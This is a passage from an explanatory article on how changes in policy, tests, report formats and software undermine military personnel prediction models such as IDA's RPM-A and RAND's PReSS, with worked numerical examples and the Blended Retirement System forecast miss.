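The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has measured how the value of one predictor changed over more than a decade. In 2018 it began work for the Pentagon on a model to forecast how long each service member would stay. *A new military Retention Prediction Model*, by Bishop, Guggisberg and colleagues, describes an early version, a neural network with 368 predictors trained on a 5% sample of active-duty personnel from 2000 to 2018. They tested it on other people who had served in the same years and said its purpose was prediction "under the current policy regime".

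*Retention Prediction Model* (Gelder, Marcusse and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version for the Army, RPM-A. It uses records of family, pay, units, deployments, casualties, fitness, drug tests and performance ratings, as well as data on the civilian job market. Analysts first convert the raw records into more useful facts, such as turning the date an officer's service obligation ends into the number of days remaining.

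RPM-A makes a separate prediction for each future period, such as a quarter. Write f₁(x) for the chance that a person with predictors x stays through the first quarter, and f₂(x) for the chance that the person stays through the second quarter after staying through the first. The chance of still serving after t quarters is the product of the chain:

H(t, x) = f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × fₜ(x).

In a hypothetical case, an officer's chances of staying through each of the next four quarters are 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95. The third is lowest because the officer's service obligation ends that quarter. The chance of still serving after a year is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%.

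Small errors compound when a forecast multiplies quarterly probabilities together. If the model predicts a 99% chance of staying each quarter and a new policy has lowered the true figure to 98%, the forecast is one percentage point too high after one quarter. After 12 quarters, the forecast is 89% and the true figure is 78%.

RPM-A estimates each f with gradient-boosted trees. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each mainly to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, unlike the random forest behind AutoCSL, which builds its trees separately. IDA found that boosting ran quickly and predicted better than the alternatives it tried. However, trees do not project time trends.

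In a test starting in September 2019, RPM-A using all its data had an AUROC of 0.933 for officers' retention over one year and 0.824 over three years. However, it missed most of the officers who left within three years. The three-year test ran through the pandemic, but a shock that made everyone more likely to stay could leave the AUROC unchanged while making the forecast number of departures wrong.

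The researchers also tested the model at many forecast dates, each time training it on the previous four years of data. They then repeated the test without the deployment records. The fall in performance shows how much those records added beyond the other predictors. Deployment was an important predictor from 2008 to 2016 but had become much less important by the 2023 presentation.

Gelder and colleagues did not attribute this change to any one policy. It could reflect concept shift, if time on deployment came to have less influence on whether officers left, or covariate shift, if fewer officers deployed. In an invented example of covariate shift, 30% of officers who have deployed leave, compared with 20% of the others. A model that uses only whether an officer has deployed has an AUROC of 0.57 if half of all officers have deployed. If only 5% have, its AUROC is 0.51, even though each group's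 rate of leaving is unchanged.

An analyst could distinguish these explanations by comparing, for each year, the departure rates of similar officers who had and had not deployed. The distinction matters for planning because, if deployments had only become rarer, the old link could become important again in the next large war, and a model trained on four quiet years would have few cases to learn it from.

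### Forecasts and "what if" questions

The RPM-A presentation warns that the forecasts "assume that patterns in the past will continue" and that the model cannot identify what causes people to stay. An earlier IDA paper, *Leveraging Machine Learning in Defense Personnel Analyses* (Lockwood, Gelder and colleagues, 2020), explains why this matters by separating forecasts from "what if" questions. A forecast estimates how many people will stay if conditions continue. A "what if" question might be how many would stay if Congress replaced the typical four-year enlistment contract with a choice of one to six years.

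Machine learning can improve forecasts of who will leave active duty. About 12% of service members leave each year. When IDA used its model to list the 12% most likely to leave, the list included 61.4% of those who left. A list made with the services' usual method, which relies on past averages by occupation and years of service, included 33.4%.

A model that forecasts retention accurately can still be useless for predicting what would happen if a policy changed. Suppose a service offers a retention bonus only in jobs that are hard to keep filled. Of the people offered the bonus, 60% stay, compared with 80% of people in other jobs. A model trained on these records would correctly forecast lower retention among people offered the bonus. If analysts then used it to predict the effect of offering everyone a bonus, it would predict that retention in the other jobs would fall from 80% to 60%.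 But the bonus may have raised retention in the hard-to-fill jobs from 50% to 60%. The records don't show this because everyone in those jobs was offered the bonus.

Researchers can answer the question with an experiment that gives similar people different offers. Lockwood and colleagues describe one from 1982 to 1984, in which the Army offered recruits in most of the country $5,000 for a four-year enlistment. It offered $8,000 for the same term in one smaller area and, in another, a choice between $8,000 for four years and $4,000 for three. Only recruits with higher test scores could get the larger bonuses. Compared with the $5,000 offer, the offers in the two smaller areas raised the number of high-quality recruits in the eligible jobs by 32% to 42%, but raised the total number of recruits by only 4% to 5%.

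Experiments are much harder to run on something like a pension, which affects decisions over 20 years. Experiments also don't show whether a result from the early 1980s would hold today.

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976, in what economists call the Lucas critique. People base their decisions partly on what they expect to happen under the current rules, so a statistical link between their circumstances and their decisions depends on those rules. When a government changes the rules, people revise their expectations and may decide differently, which makes the old link unreliable for predicting the effect of the change.

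Under the traditional American military pension system, a member who left before completing 20 years of service got no pension. A soldier with 17 years therefore had a strong reason to stay for three more, and a model trained on such careers would predict that people with 17 years rarely leave. If Congress let members earn a pension gradually, soldiers with 17 years would have less reason to stay. Their records would look the same, so the model would make the same prediction, which could now be badly wrong.

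In the earlier notation, the chance of the outcome is P(Y|X,R), where R stands for the rules. If all the training data come from one set of rules, they contain no direct information about another, and adding more data from the old rules does not fix this. The same lack of overlap occurs when a school has no past records for Bs. Under the critique, some forecasts can remain accurate after a rule change. A minor change may affect few people, but we cannot tell how many from the old data alone.

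### Modelling the decision to stay

Structural models are economists' main response to this problem. An analyst makes an assumption about how people decide and uses their past choices to estimate their preferences, such as how much they value future income. The analyst then changes the rules in the model and calculates what people with the same preferences would do.

The Annualized Cost of Leaving model of the late 1970s was an early military retention model. According to CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, it predicted reenlistment from the difference between the total pay a person could expect in the military and as a civilian. *A Dynamic Retention Model for Air Force Officers* (Gotz and McCall, 1984) describes a model in which officers in an uncertain environment repeatedly decide whether to leave, and those who stay can reconsider the following year. This model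 became the Dynamic Retention Model of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon.

Ahn and Menichini, in *Optimal Talent Management of the Acquisition Workforce in Response to COVID-19*, applied the same approach to Pentagon employees who buy and maintain equipment. In their model, a worker in year t compares the value of staying, S(t), with the value of leaving, L(t):

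S(t) = Wm(t) + ωm + β E[V(t+1)] + εm(t)

L(t) = Wc(t) + ωc + β E[L(t+1)] + εc(t)

V(t) = the larger of S(t) and L(t).

Wm is pay in the government job, and Wc is pay in a civilian one. The ω terms are the worker's taste for each kind of work, expressed in money. The ε terms are unpredictable events, such as a recession. E[ ] means the expected value, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of future income. The value of staying includes V(t+1), the value of having the choice again next year. The value of leaving includes only L(t+1), because leaving is permanent in the model, although about 6% of those who left came back. A computer solves the equations backwards from the last year of working life.

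A simplified pension example shows how such a model predicts the effect of a new rule. An officer has served ten years and needs ten more to earn a pension worth $400,000 on the day it begins. A civilian job would pay $20,000 a year more, β is 0.9, and there are no unpredictable events. An officer who left partway through would give up some of the higher civilian pay and still earn no pension, so the only sensible plans are to leave now or serve all ten years.

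Staying costs $20,000 in the first year, 0.9 × $20,000 in the second, and so on, for a total of about $130,300. The pension is ten years away, so it is worth 0.9¹⁰ × $400,000 today, or about $139,500. That is about $9,200 more than staying costs, so the officer stays.

If a reform cuts the pension by 20%, it is worth about $111,600 today, $18,700 less than the cost of staying, so the officer leaves. A payment of just over $18,700 now, on condition that the officer serves for a few more years, would reverse the decision. By then, the pension would be close enough to make staying worthwhile without another payment.

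A second officer has the same file but values military life at $5,000 a year. Staying costs this officer about $97,700, so the officer stays under either pension. Both officers stayed under the old rule, so a forecasting model would predict that both will stay under the new one. The structural model can't identify which officer has which taste, but it can estimate how common each taste is from how people responded to past differences in pay and career prospects. It then predicts what share of officers will leave.

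This result assumes that tastes and β stay the same when the rule changes, and that every officer understands the new pension and chooses the best plan. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise noted in *Three Models of Retirement* (1992) that more complex models may assume calculations that most people cannot do, so they do not necessarily describe behaviour better than simpler ones.

Retention models also usually assume that people respond the same way to a dollar of pay in any form. CNA includes bonuses with other pay when it compares military and civilian jobs, so it can estimate the effect of a bonus that nobody has offered before. That estimate will be wrong if people respond more strongly to a lump sum than to the same value in future pay.

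Changes in duties are harder to model than changes in pay. Lockwood and colleagues wrote that existing military models relied almost entirely on pay and a general taste for service, because including family, location and deployments took too much computation. Doubling the length of deployments could change people's taste for service, which such a model holds fixed.

CNA (2026) presents its current Dynamic Decision Model as an answer to this limitation. The model includes deployments, promotion prospects, marriage and children. To study an unprecedented deployment schedule, analysts change the chances of deploying in the model and simulate the resulting careers. The simulation still uses a value of deployment estimated from past schedules. That estimate may work well for a schedule slightly heavier than any before, but members might react very differently to one twice as heavy.

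### Structural forecasts checked against results

*The Dynamic Retention Model* (Mattock and Asch, 2023) called RAND's model "particularly suited" to major compensation changes that have no historical precedent. A good match with past retention rates can't establish this, because a forecasting model can match them too. To establish it, researchers need to make predictions before a new policy takes effect and then compare them with what people do.

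Knapp, Hosek and colleagues at RAND made such a comparison for schoolteachers in *Predicting Retention Behavior* (2019), using a similar model. They studied an offer that Chicago made to its senior teachers in the 2016–17 school year. Teachers who agreed to retire would get $1,500 for each year of service, but only if at least 1,500 teachers signed up. The researchers predicted that 588 of 2,696 eligible teachers (22%) would accept. In fact, 748 of 2,600 (29%) did, and the city withdrew the offer.

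The model correctly predicted whether the offer would attract 1,500 people, which was the most important practical question, and how acceptance would vary with age and years of service. But it predicted that 73% of those who accepted would have retired anyway, leaving about 160 retirements caused by the offer. Its forecast was also 160 short, so the error was as large as the effect the city wanted to produce.

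Knapp and colleagues suggested that teachers may have been more eager to leave because of school closures and budget cuts, which the model did not include. When they added a general push to leave to the model, the predicted acceptance rate came close to the real one. They chose this adjustment after seeing the real rate, so the match shows that their explanation is possible but not that the model could have predicted the rate.

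The Blended Retirement System, which the US armed forces introduced in January 2018, was a much larger test. According to Blackwell's synopsis of a RAND study, the reform cut the pension from 2.5% to 2.0% of basic pay for each year served, so a member with 20 years of service gets 40% of basic pay instead of 50%. In return, members get government contributions to a savings account, most of which they can keep if they leave early, and a mid-career bonus called continuation pay.

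Active-duty members who had served less than 12 years could switch to the new blended retirement system during 2018 or keep the old one. The Pentagon needed to know how many would switch to be able to estimate its future costs. Stars and Stripes reported an early forecast from RAND's model, and *'Blended' Military Retirement Plan Not as Popular as Projected* (2019) gave a higher one that Pentagon actuaries made with RAND's help. Philpott's *Final Opt-in Rates for Blended Retirement Yield More Surprises* gives the final counts.

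| | Early forecast | Actuaries' forecast | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active duty | 740,000 | 862,000 | 322,820 |
| Reserve and National Guard | 176,000 | 202,000 | 80,135 |

The services' published percentages imply that about 980,000 active-duty members could choose whether to switch. The higher forecast therefore meant that nearly nine in ten would switch, but only a third did.

The forecast was high because many members would have gained from switching, at least on paper. Only about 19% of active-duty members serve for 20 years, so most people under the old system would leave with no pension. But members may have expected to stay longer than they were likely to, distrusted an unfamiliar plan, or never made a decision.

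In most services, members who did nothing kept the old pension. The Marine Corps required everyone to choose, and 59.4% of its eligible active-duty members switched to the new plan, compared with 32.6% in the Navy and 25.5% in the Army. This suggests that inertia mattered, and a model that compares only the value of the two plans omits it. The comparison is not conclusive, because the new plan also suited more Marines, who are younger and less likely to make a career of the service. A Pentagon official gave more credit to the Marine Corps' leaders, who had worked hard to explain the reform.

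RAND's economists accepted that the forecast had been far too high. Beth Asch told Philpott that large changes are harder to project because analysts have no experience to base their estimates on. She later described the model as particularly suited to such changes, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The Pentagon said that the model was built to predict who stays in the military, and that choosing between pension plans is a different decision. This is a fair defence of the model's retention forecasts, but it also means that the choice of plan in 2018 did not test them.

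Under those forecasts, the reform would do little harm to retention. In 2018 CNA estimated that modest continuation pay would keep as many sailors to 20 years as before, but that the minimum would produce a more junior force. An IDA review of such studies reported negligible effects on enlisted personnel. It reported a substantial effect on officers starting at about ten years of service, but moderate continuation pay could offset it.

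*Is Blended Retirement Making a Difference?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2023) reported that the effect of blended retirement on retention was still unknown, and *Retention Incentives in Action* (Huff, 2023) discussed the obstacles to a timely evaluation. Someone who joined in January 2018 will reach 10 years of service in January 2028 and 20 years in 2038.

People who switched in 2018 had already served for up to 12 years, so their later careers give earlier evidence. But those who planned to leave had the most reason to switch. If those who switched leave at higher rates than their colleagues, their plans may be the reason, not the new pension. CNA has also used its structural model to study the reform's effects on Navy retention. An estimate from such a model is not by itself an independent check on the model, because it relies on the same assumptions about how people decide.

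### The pandemic as a temporary shock

Incentives can also change when the military changes nothing. In spring 2020, unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5% to almost 15% in two months, and a secure government job became more attractive. Unemployment had peaked at 10.6% in the previous recession, according to Ahn and Menichini. A tree-based model trained on data from that period would have had no examples near 15%, so it would have grouped such rates with the highest ones in its training data.

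Figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Retention Returns to Pre-COVID Levels as More Airmen Depart* show that Air Force retention rose and then fell.

| Fiscal year | Officers who stayed | Enlisted members who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| 2019 | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 93.7% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| 2022 | 93.1% | 89.4% |

Because most people stay in any year, a small change in the share who stay means a proportionally larger change in the number planners must replace. The share of enlisted members who left rose from 8.9% in 2020 to 10.6% in 2022, an increase of almost a fifth. A forecast that carried the 2020 rate forward would have missed 170 departures for every 10,000 enlisted members.

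Besides the pandemic, Air Force policies influenced retention. The service cut the number of career fields eligible for reenlistment bonuses, then began adding fields again in 2021. It also discharged hundreds of people who refused the COVID-19 vaccine. A spokeswoman said it was too early to link the changes in retention to the pandemic, and the 2022 rates were close to those of 2018.

Ahn and Menichini used their structural model to simulate how such a shock might affect the Pentagon's civilian acquisition staff. They assumed that a fixed share of each year's shock carries over to the next. If that share is 0.7, a $10,000 fall in the value of civilian work is still $7,000 after one year and $4,900 after two. In the simulations, workers stayed longer while civilian jobs were scarce. Once the economy had largely recovered, they left faster than they would have without a pandemic.

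Retention can fall below its old level when employees who postponed leaving finally go. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees normally leave each year, but in a bad year only 60 do, because 40 decide to wait. The next year begins with 940 people. If those 40 now leave, along with 10% of the other 900, there are 130 departures, or nearly 14%. A model trained on the bad year would predict 6%, or about 56 departures. A model trained on normal years would predict 94, which is still too low, because it has no record of who was waiting.

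The Air Force figures are consistent with this pattern but do not confirm the simulation. They cover uniformed personnel, many of whom can leave only when a contract ends, and the rates fell at most 0.6 percentage points below their 2019 levels.

### Thirty-year forecasts from past careers

The Air Force is now developing forecasts that cover a much longer period. DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, described CASTLE, a set of applications that the Air Force Manpower Analysis Agency was testing in January 2026. Its developers trained it on decades of data, including promotion, retention and recruitment rates. They intend it to show how current recruiting and staffing decisions will affect the force for up to 30 years. One analyst said that predictions for the first year or two are fairly certain and that AI helps with later years "by using historical patterns".

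Long-term forecasts depend heavily on which patterns continue. The first people to join under the Blended Retirement System have served less than nine years, so no record covers a full career under its rules. CASTLE's data on how many members stay from their 15th year to their 20th come from people who joined when the old pension was the only one.

The developers also want leaders to be able to adjust a plan and see the effect. If leaders change only the number of recruits, past retention rates may give a reasonable estimate. But if they change bonuses or promotion rates, people may respond by staying or leaving at different rates, and the tool would need a tested way to predict that response. The Air Force expects CASTLE to be more accurate than its older methods, but the DVIDS account gives no test results.

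To backtest a 30-year forecast, analysts would have to make it using only what the Air Force knew in about 1996, then compare it with the force of 2026. They could run many shorter tests, which would show how quickly accuracy falls over five or ten years. But even several decades of records contain only one or two 30-year periods that do not overlap, each with its own wars, recessions and pension rules.

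## Changes in tests, forms and definitions

Measurement change occurs when a field in a personnel file keeps its name but the institution records something different in it. Suppose the school in the course example puts candidates in group A if they pass an entry test and in group B if they fail it. The next 1,000 candidates are just like the previous ones, and the course is the same, but the school has switched to an easier entry test. Half of the 200 people who would have failed the old test pass the new one and go into group A. If they pass the course at group B's usual rate, 40 of these 100 people will pass.

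| | Old entry test | Easier entry test |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | 800, of whom 70% pass | 900, of whom 67% pass |
| Recorded as B | 200, of whom 40% pass | 100, of whom 40% pass |
| Passes the model predicts | 640 | 670 |
| Actual passes | 640 | 640 |

The mix of people has not changed and As have not become worse at the course, but an analyst who had only the records would conclude that both had happened. Reweighting the old records to match the apparent new mix gives 670 passes, which is wrong. The old total of 640 needed no adjustment. Combining the old and new records doesn't work either, because As in the combined data pass at 68%, which is too low for people who took the old test and too high for people who took the new one.

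### The misnormed entrance test

In January 1976, all the US armed forces began using new forms of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the test that helps decide who may enlist. The table for converting raw scores on these forms into percentiles, which compared applicants with people who had served in the Second World War, was wrong. It gave low scorers percentiles that were too high, so many applicants who should have fallen below the minimum score passed.

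More than 300,000 people who enlisted between 1976 and 1980 would not have qualified on a correct scale. For fiscal year 1979, the services had reported that about 5% of recruits came from the lowest category the law allowed them to enlist, the 10th to 30th percentiles. On the corrected scale, the share was about 30% overall and nearly half in the Army.

Analysts confirmed the error by giving the same people both the new forms and an older test with an established scale. The Pentagon reported the problem to Congress in 1980 and introduced replacement forms that October. It also gave the test to nearly 12,000 young Americans so that it could compare applicants with an up-to-date population. Congress limited the share of low-scoring recruits, and the services began a long research programme on how well test scores predict job performance.

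The misnorming was an error in the score scale, not drift in a learned model. The table was wrong from the start and did not become less accurate over time. But a hypothetical learned model trained on the scores of recruits from before 1976 would have overestimated the ability of later recruits with inflated scores, and so would have predicted too few failures in training.

### Fitness scores and retirement requests

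A predictor can also change abruptly when an institution replaces a test. On 1 June 2025 the US Army replaced the Army Combat Fitness Test, which had six events worth up to 100 points each, with the Army Fitness Test, which has five. The new test omits the standing power throw, so the maximum score fell from 600 points to 500. The general minimum fell from 360 to 300, which is still 60 points per event, and the Army set a higher minimum of 350 for combat specialties.

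If a database stores the old and new totals in one "fitness score" field, the recorded score of a soldier who earns 80 points in every event falls from 480 to 400, even though the soldier is just as fit. A model trained on the old totals could treat this drop as a sharp decline in fitness.

Dividing each total by its maximum would fix that error, since both scores would become 80%, but it would not recover the missing event's result. In combat specialties, the Army also began scoring men and women of the same age on one scale, so the same performance can earn a woman a lower score than before. IDA's Army retention model, RPM-A, uses fitness records, but any effect of the new test on it is hypothetical.

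The Army's 2026 rule requiring 12 to 24 months' notice of retirement changes the meaning of a simpler field, whether a soldier has a request on file. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 soldiers who are eligible to retire do so each year, evenly through the year, with others taking their places. Suppose too that they used to file six months ahead and now file 18 months ahead. (These habits are invented to show the effect.)

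| On any given day | Filing 6 months ahead | Filing 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers with a request on file | 100 | 300 |
| Share of them who leave within a year | 100% | 67% |
| Soldiers with no request on file | 900 | 700 |
| Share of them who leave within a year | 11% | 0% |

A model trained on the old pattern would now predict that all 300 soldiers with requests and 11% of the other 700 will leave within a year. That is about 378 departures, when the true number is still 200. Once analysts retrain the model, the yes-or-no request field will be more useful than before, because no one without a request can leave within the year. A model that used the requested retirement date instead would avoid most of the error even before retraining.

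The absence of a request has also become harder to interpret. Federal News Network reported that soldiers cannot file one while the Army is considering them for a new assignment or after it has ordered them to move. A soldier who has not filed a request may therefore want to stay or may be waiting until they are allowed to file.

### A scoring system that learned from clipped bullets

Changes to written reports are harder to correct for than changes to a single score because a report's meaning lies in thousands of words. RAND's Personnel Records Scoring System (PReSS) is a prototype that processes Air Force performance reports. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) used it to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores that boards gave officers when choosing whom to send for further education.

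The simplest versions of PReSS record which terms each report contains and learn from past decisions how much weight to give each term. They predicted about as well as deep learning with large neural networks, and analysts could see which terms had produced a score. The researchers credited much of this success to the constrained language of the reports.

Raters wrote in "bullets", fragments that had to fit on one line and were full of acronyms and shortened words. In an interview with Federal News Network about an earlier version, Schulker said officers learn which phrases to reserve for top performers. For example, the word "joint" was a strong signal because raters recommended their best officers for jobs on the Joint Staff, which serves all the armed forces.

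The Air Force then replaced the bullets with plain sentences, each of which must describe an action and its effect. Its *Writing Guide for Using Airman Leadership Qualities* (2023) called the bullets difficult to understand and too narrowly focused on results. Raters now have 350 characters for each of four areas, such as "leading people", and can use only approved abbreviations. The guide also tells them to avoid clichéd superlatives and overly common descriptors, which may be the terms that a model learned to score highly.

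The change reached different records at different times.

| Record | Move to full sentences |
|---|---|
| Award nominations | 1 October 2022 |
| Officers' reports | During 2023, in stages by rank |
| Chief master sergeants' reports | During 2023 |
| Other enlisted reports | In stages, with one form for all enlisted ranks from 17 January 2024 |

*Air Force to Launch Narrative Performance Statements* (Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs, 2022) gives the date for awards. For reports, the August 2023 instruction prescribed the new form for officers but, among enlisted ranks, only for chief master sergeants. The *Air Force Guidance Memorandum to Air Force Instruction 36-2406* (2024) extended the form to every enlisted rank.

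The U.S. Air Force's *Transition to Performance Statements and ALQ Evaluations* (2022) used reports' closing dates, rather than a single calendar date, to separate old reports from new ones, and it allowed bullets to continue on existing forms in the new software. An analyst therefore has to check which form a rater used, because the year and the software are not enough to identify it.

RAND's summaries of its 2024 and 2025 reports on PReSS do not describe a test in which a model trained on bullets scored the new sentences. The effect of the change on such a model is therefore a prediction. To see how it might occur, take a model that gives each report the score

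s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is 1 if the report contains a certain term and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the weight of that term, and b is a starting value. The model converts s into a probability of promotion, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that b is −1 and that a strong report used to contain three of the terms the model knows.

| What the rater wants to convey | Weight | Old bullet | New sentence |
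|---|---|---|---|
| First of 14 majors | 1.0 | "#1/14" | "#1/14" |
| Ready to command a squadron | 1.2 | "sq/cc" | "squadron commander" |
| A good leader | 0.6 | "ldr" | "leader" |
| Score s | | 1.8 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of promotion | | 86% | 50% |

The rater's opinion hasn't changed, but the model responds only to the ranking. A weak report that contained none of the terms would get 27% in either format, so the gap between the scores of strong and weak officers would also shrink.

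The real effect could be smaller. "Joint" is an ordinary word that can appear in a sentence, and the U.S. Air Force's *ALQ Evaluation Transformation* (2023) lists ranking against peers among the items the new reports keep. The effect could also be larger if words that were rare in bullets, and so have unreliable weights, are common in sentences. A new writing style would be easy to detect because many familiar terms would disappear, unlike the new syllabus in the course example, which left the model's inputs unchanged.

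Schulker told Federal News Network that the model could adapt as narratives changed, since it finds signals without anyone specifying them. Analysts don't have to write a new list of terms, but the model still has to learn new weights from board decisions on reports in the new format. Those decisions take time to accumulate, and an officer's file can contain both formats for years. Until there are enough decisions, the model would interpret only the old format well.

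The latest version of PReSS may be less exposed to the problem. *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to enlisted personnel and found that the best models combined the text of reports with structured fields from the personnel database. The researchers recommended maintaining this combined model and extracting both kinds of data regularly. They claim in their summary that the updated tool "adapts more readily to potential changes in data over time", but the summary does not explain how or report a test of the claim.

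Combining text with structured fields would help because a change in writing style doesn't alter a field such as time in rank, so the model would lose only part of its information. But it would still give the text its old weight until someone retrained it. Structured fields can change too, as with the fitness test.

The Air Force had changed its writing style before. *The Subtle Art of Evaluation*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a 1995 review made bullets mandatory because the narratives had grown long and often revealed little about performance. Training data covering several decades would therefore include long prose, bullets and the new short sentences, so adding data from earlier years would not necessarily make a model better at reading current reports.

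The Air Force also asked RAND to find out whether the 2023 changes were having their intended effects, according to RAND's *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Air Force Performance Evaluation System*. Whether a model trained on bullets still works on the reports is a separate question, because sentences that are clearer to human readers could still cause errors in the model's output.

### When "promoted" means something else

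The outcome a model predicts can also change in meaning. In March 2020 the Air Force split its single large group of officers into smaller groups that compete separately for promotion. Military Times' *Officer promotions still competitive, but no decision on 5-year window* (2022) reported that officials expected an officer's chances of promotion to stay about the same in fiscal year 2023. However, the chances within some groups can change a lot even when the overall rate stays steady.

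Suppose 70 pilots and 30 other officers compete for 60 promotions. In a single competition, 50 pilots (71%) and 10 of the other officers (33%) are promoted. If the service instead holds separate competitions for the two groups and promotes 60% of each, 42 pilots and 18 other officers are promoted. The overall rate is still 60%, but a model trained on the single competition would estimate the other officers' chance at 33% when it is now 60%.

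This is concept shift for a model that only forecasts promotions. It is also measurement change if the model uses promotion as a proxy for merit, because "promoted" used to mean that a board preferred an officer to most competitors from every field and now means that a board preferred the officer to competitors from similar fields. Recording both kinds of promotion in one column would treat them as the same achievement.

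A change in what a board sees can have a similar effect even if the competition stays the same. The armed forces removed photographs from officers' promotion files, and the Army also removed names and most other identifying details. Military Times' *Ditching promotion file photos may have helped minorities, report says* (2023) described a RAND study that found better promotion results for minority officers after the change. RAND called the evidence preliminary, and other policies could have contributed to the improvement.

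If the photographs did influence boards, older promotion decisions partly reflect a bias that newer ones do not. A model trained on both would learn an average of the two. It might reproduce some of the old bias even without photographs in its data, because other details in a file can be correlated with race. This effect on a model is hypothetical.

Institutions can also redefine a predictor by changing a formula. After its first evaluation board for master sergeants in 2015, the Air Force began to calculate certain enlisted promotion points from only an airman's last three reports in the current grade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changes to Enlisted Evaluation, Promotion Systems*. Suppose points were a simple average. The same five reports, scored 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, would earn an airman 4.2 points if all five counted but 5 points if only the last three did.

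### Software that reads the same record differently

Even if the test, form and outcome stay the same, the software that converts records into model input can change. A system that scores old paper reports, for example, first has to turn scanned pages into text. Schulker, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?*, found this feasible but said that older documents needed extensive tuning and computing time. Tuning choices affect the text the model receives.

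An update to the program that divides text into terms could change an officer's score even if the stored report and the model stay the same. For example, the old version might split "joint-staff" into "joint" and "staff", while the new version keeps it as one term. A model that gives positive weight to "joint" would no longer find that word in the report, so the score would fall. Checking the model's version number would not reveal the cause, because the update affected a different program.

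Software can also lose a record before any model uses it. In early 2022, the Air Force introduced myEval, a system for writing and submitting reports. Air Force Times' *Air Force resumes myEval rollout after months of debugging* (2023) reported that the system had trouble with basic tasks such as adding reports to official records. The Air Force paused myEval that November, and staff submitted reports through another system until an updated version arrived in March 2023. AviationPros' *Air Force Reveals Upgrade To Troubled myEval Performance Reporting System* (2023) reported that the first version had also sent some reports to the wrong rating officials.

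No published evidence links these faults to an error in a predictive model, but they could have changed what a missing report meant. In most years, a missing report might mean that an officer was at school or had changed jobs, and a model could learn to treat it that way. In 2022, the software might simply have failed to file it.

### Versions, conversion tables and overlap

The simplest defence is to label every value with the version of whatever produced it. For a fitness score, a database would store the name of the test, the date and the scoring table alongside the score. For a written report, it would store the form number and the version of the software that extracted the text. Analysts call these versioned fields. They let an analyst train a model on one version at a time, or block it from scoring versions that weren't in its training data, but they don't make old and new values comparable.

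It also helps to keep the original measurements. The Army can score the same performance under either set of rules if it has a soldier's running time and the weight lifted, but not if it has only the total score.

A conversion table estimates what a result on one measure would have been on another. A common method matches percentiles. Suppose a group of soldiers takes both an old and a new fitness test, and 30% score below 420 on the old test and 30% score below 345 on the new one. The table treats an old 420 as equal to a new 345, and analysts repeat this for other scores. Because the method matches positions in a ranking, it works best if the two tests measure nearly the same thing. Using a single table may also be unfair if the relationship between the tests differs between groups, such as men and women.

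The ASVAB case shows that a conversion table can itself cause the error. Precision matters most near a cutoff, where there may be few test-takers to base the table on. An estimate of the 10th percentile has a standard error of about one percentage point if 1,000 people take both tests, and three points if 100 do. If the sample includes only recruits who have already qualified, it contains few or no people below the old minimum, so the lower part of the table has to rest on assumptions.

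To collect the data for a table, an institution needs a period in which it runs the old and new measures together. In the course example, the school could have some candidates take both entry tests. It would find that 100 of every 900 people who pass the easier test would have failed the old one. Without waiting for any course results, it could calculate a new score for As:

(800 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.40) / 900 = 0.67.

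This correction works if the 100 are typical Bs. If the easier test picks out the better Bs, the true figure is higher, and later results will show by how much. The school could not have made this correction after the syllabus changed, because comparing two entry tests does not show how people will do on a new course.

Overlap takes more work for written reports, since raters would have to describe the same person twice. A sample of a few hundred would be enough to show whether a model's scores fall when only the format changes. The Air Force introduced its new form rank by rank, so for part of 2023 officers' reports were in sentences while many enlisted reports were still in bullets. Comparing those reports can't replace an overlap sample, because any difference in scores could come from the ranks themselves. When an outcome is redefined, two panels could judge the same files, one under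 the old rules and one under the new.

Software changes are the easiest to check because analysts can run the old and new versions on the same stored documents as often as they like and list every person whose score changes. They need to do this before deleting the old version.

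## How scores change the behaviour they predict

Some changes in people's records happen only because somebody uses a predictive model, whereas a new syllabus or a replaced fitness test would affect those records anyway. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates them as likely to default, and the extra cost makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this effect performative prediction.

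In the course example, θ denotes a model, the pair of scores 70% for As and 40% for Bs, and D(θ) denotes the joint pattern of predictors and outcomes when that model is in use. Ordinary training assumes that this pattern is the same whichever model the school adopts. If D(θ) depends on θ, a test on old records measures how well the model predicts data from before anyone used it, and using the model may produce different data.

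The data distribution D(θ) can depend on the model's parameters θ in three ways. Candidates and raters can change what goes into the files, managers can treat people differently because of their scores, and the resulting decisions can become training data for the next model.

### Candidates and raters adapt

Suppose the school keeps its original entry test, but 100 of the 200 people in every 1,000 who would normally fail it now study and pass. The model predicts 670 graduates, as it did with the easier test. The school will get only 640 if those 100 people learned only how to pass the test, but it will get 670 if they learned skills the course requires and 70% of them pass the course. Their files look the same in both cases, so the school can tell which happened only from the course results.

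Researchers call the study of such responses strategic classification. They usually predict how candidates will respond from what those candidates stand to gain. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction needs less detail about motives because it makes assumptions only about how smoothly people's data change in response to the model.

Raters can change their behaviour too, by altering what they write. Suppose that half of all officers are strong, and that a certain phrase appears in 80% of reports on strong officers and 10% of reports on weak ones. Then 89% of the reports with the phrase describe strong officers. If raters learn that the phrase raises scores and add it to half of the weak officers' reports that lacked it, the share falls to 59%.

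### The Army's motivation questionnaire

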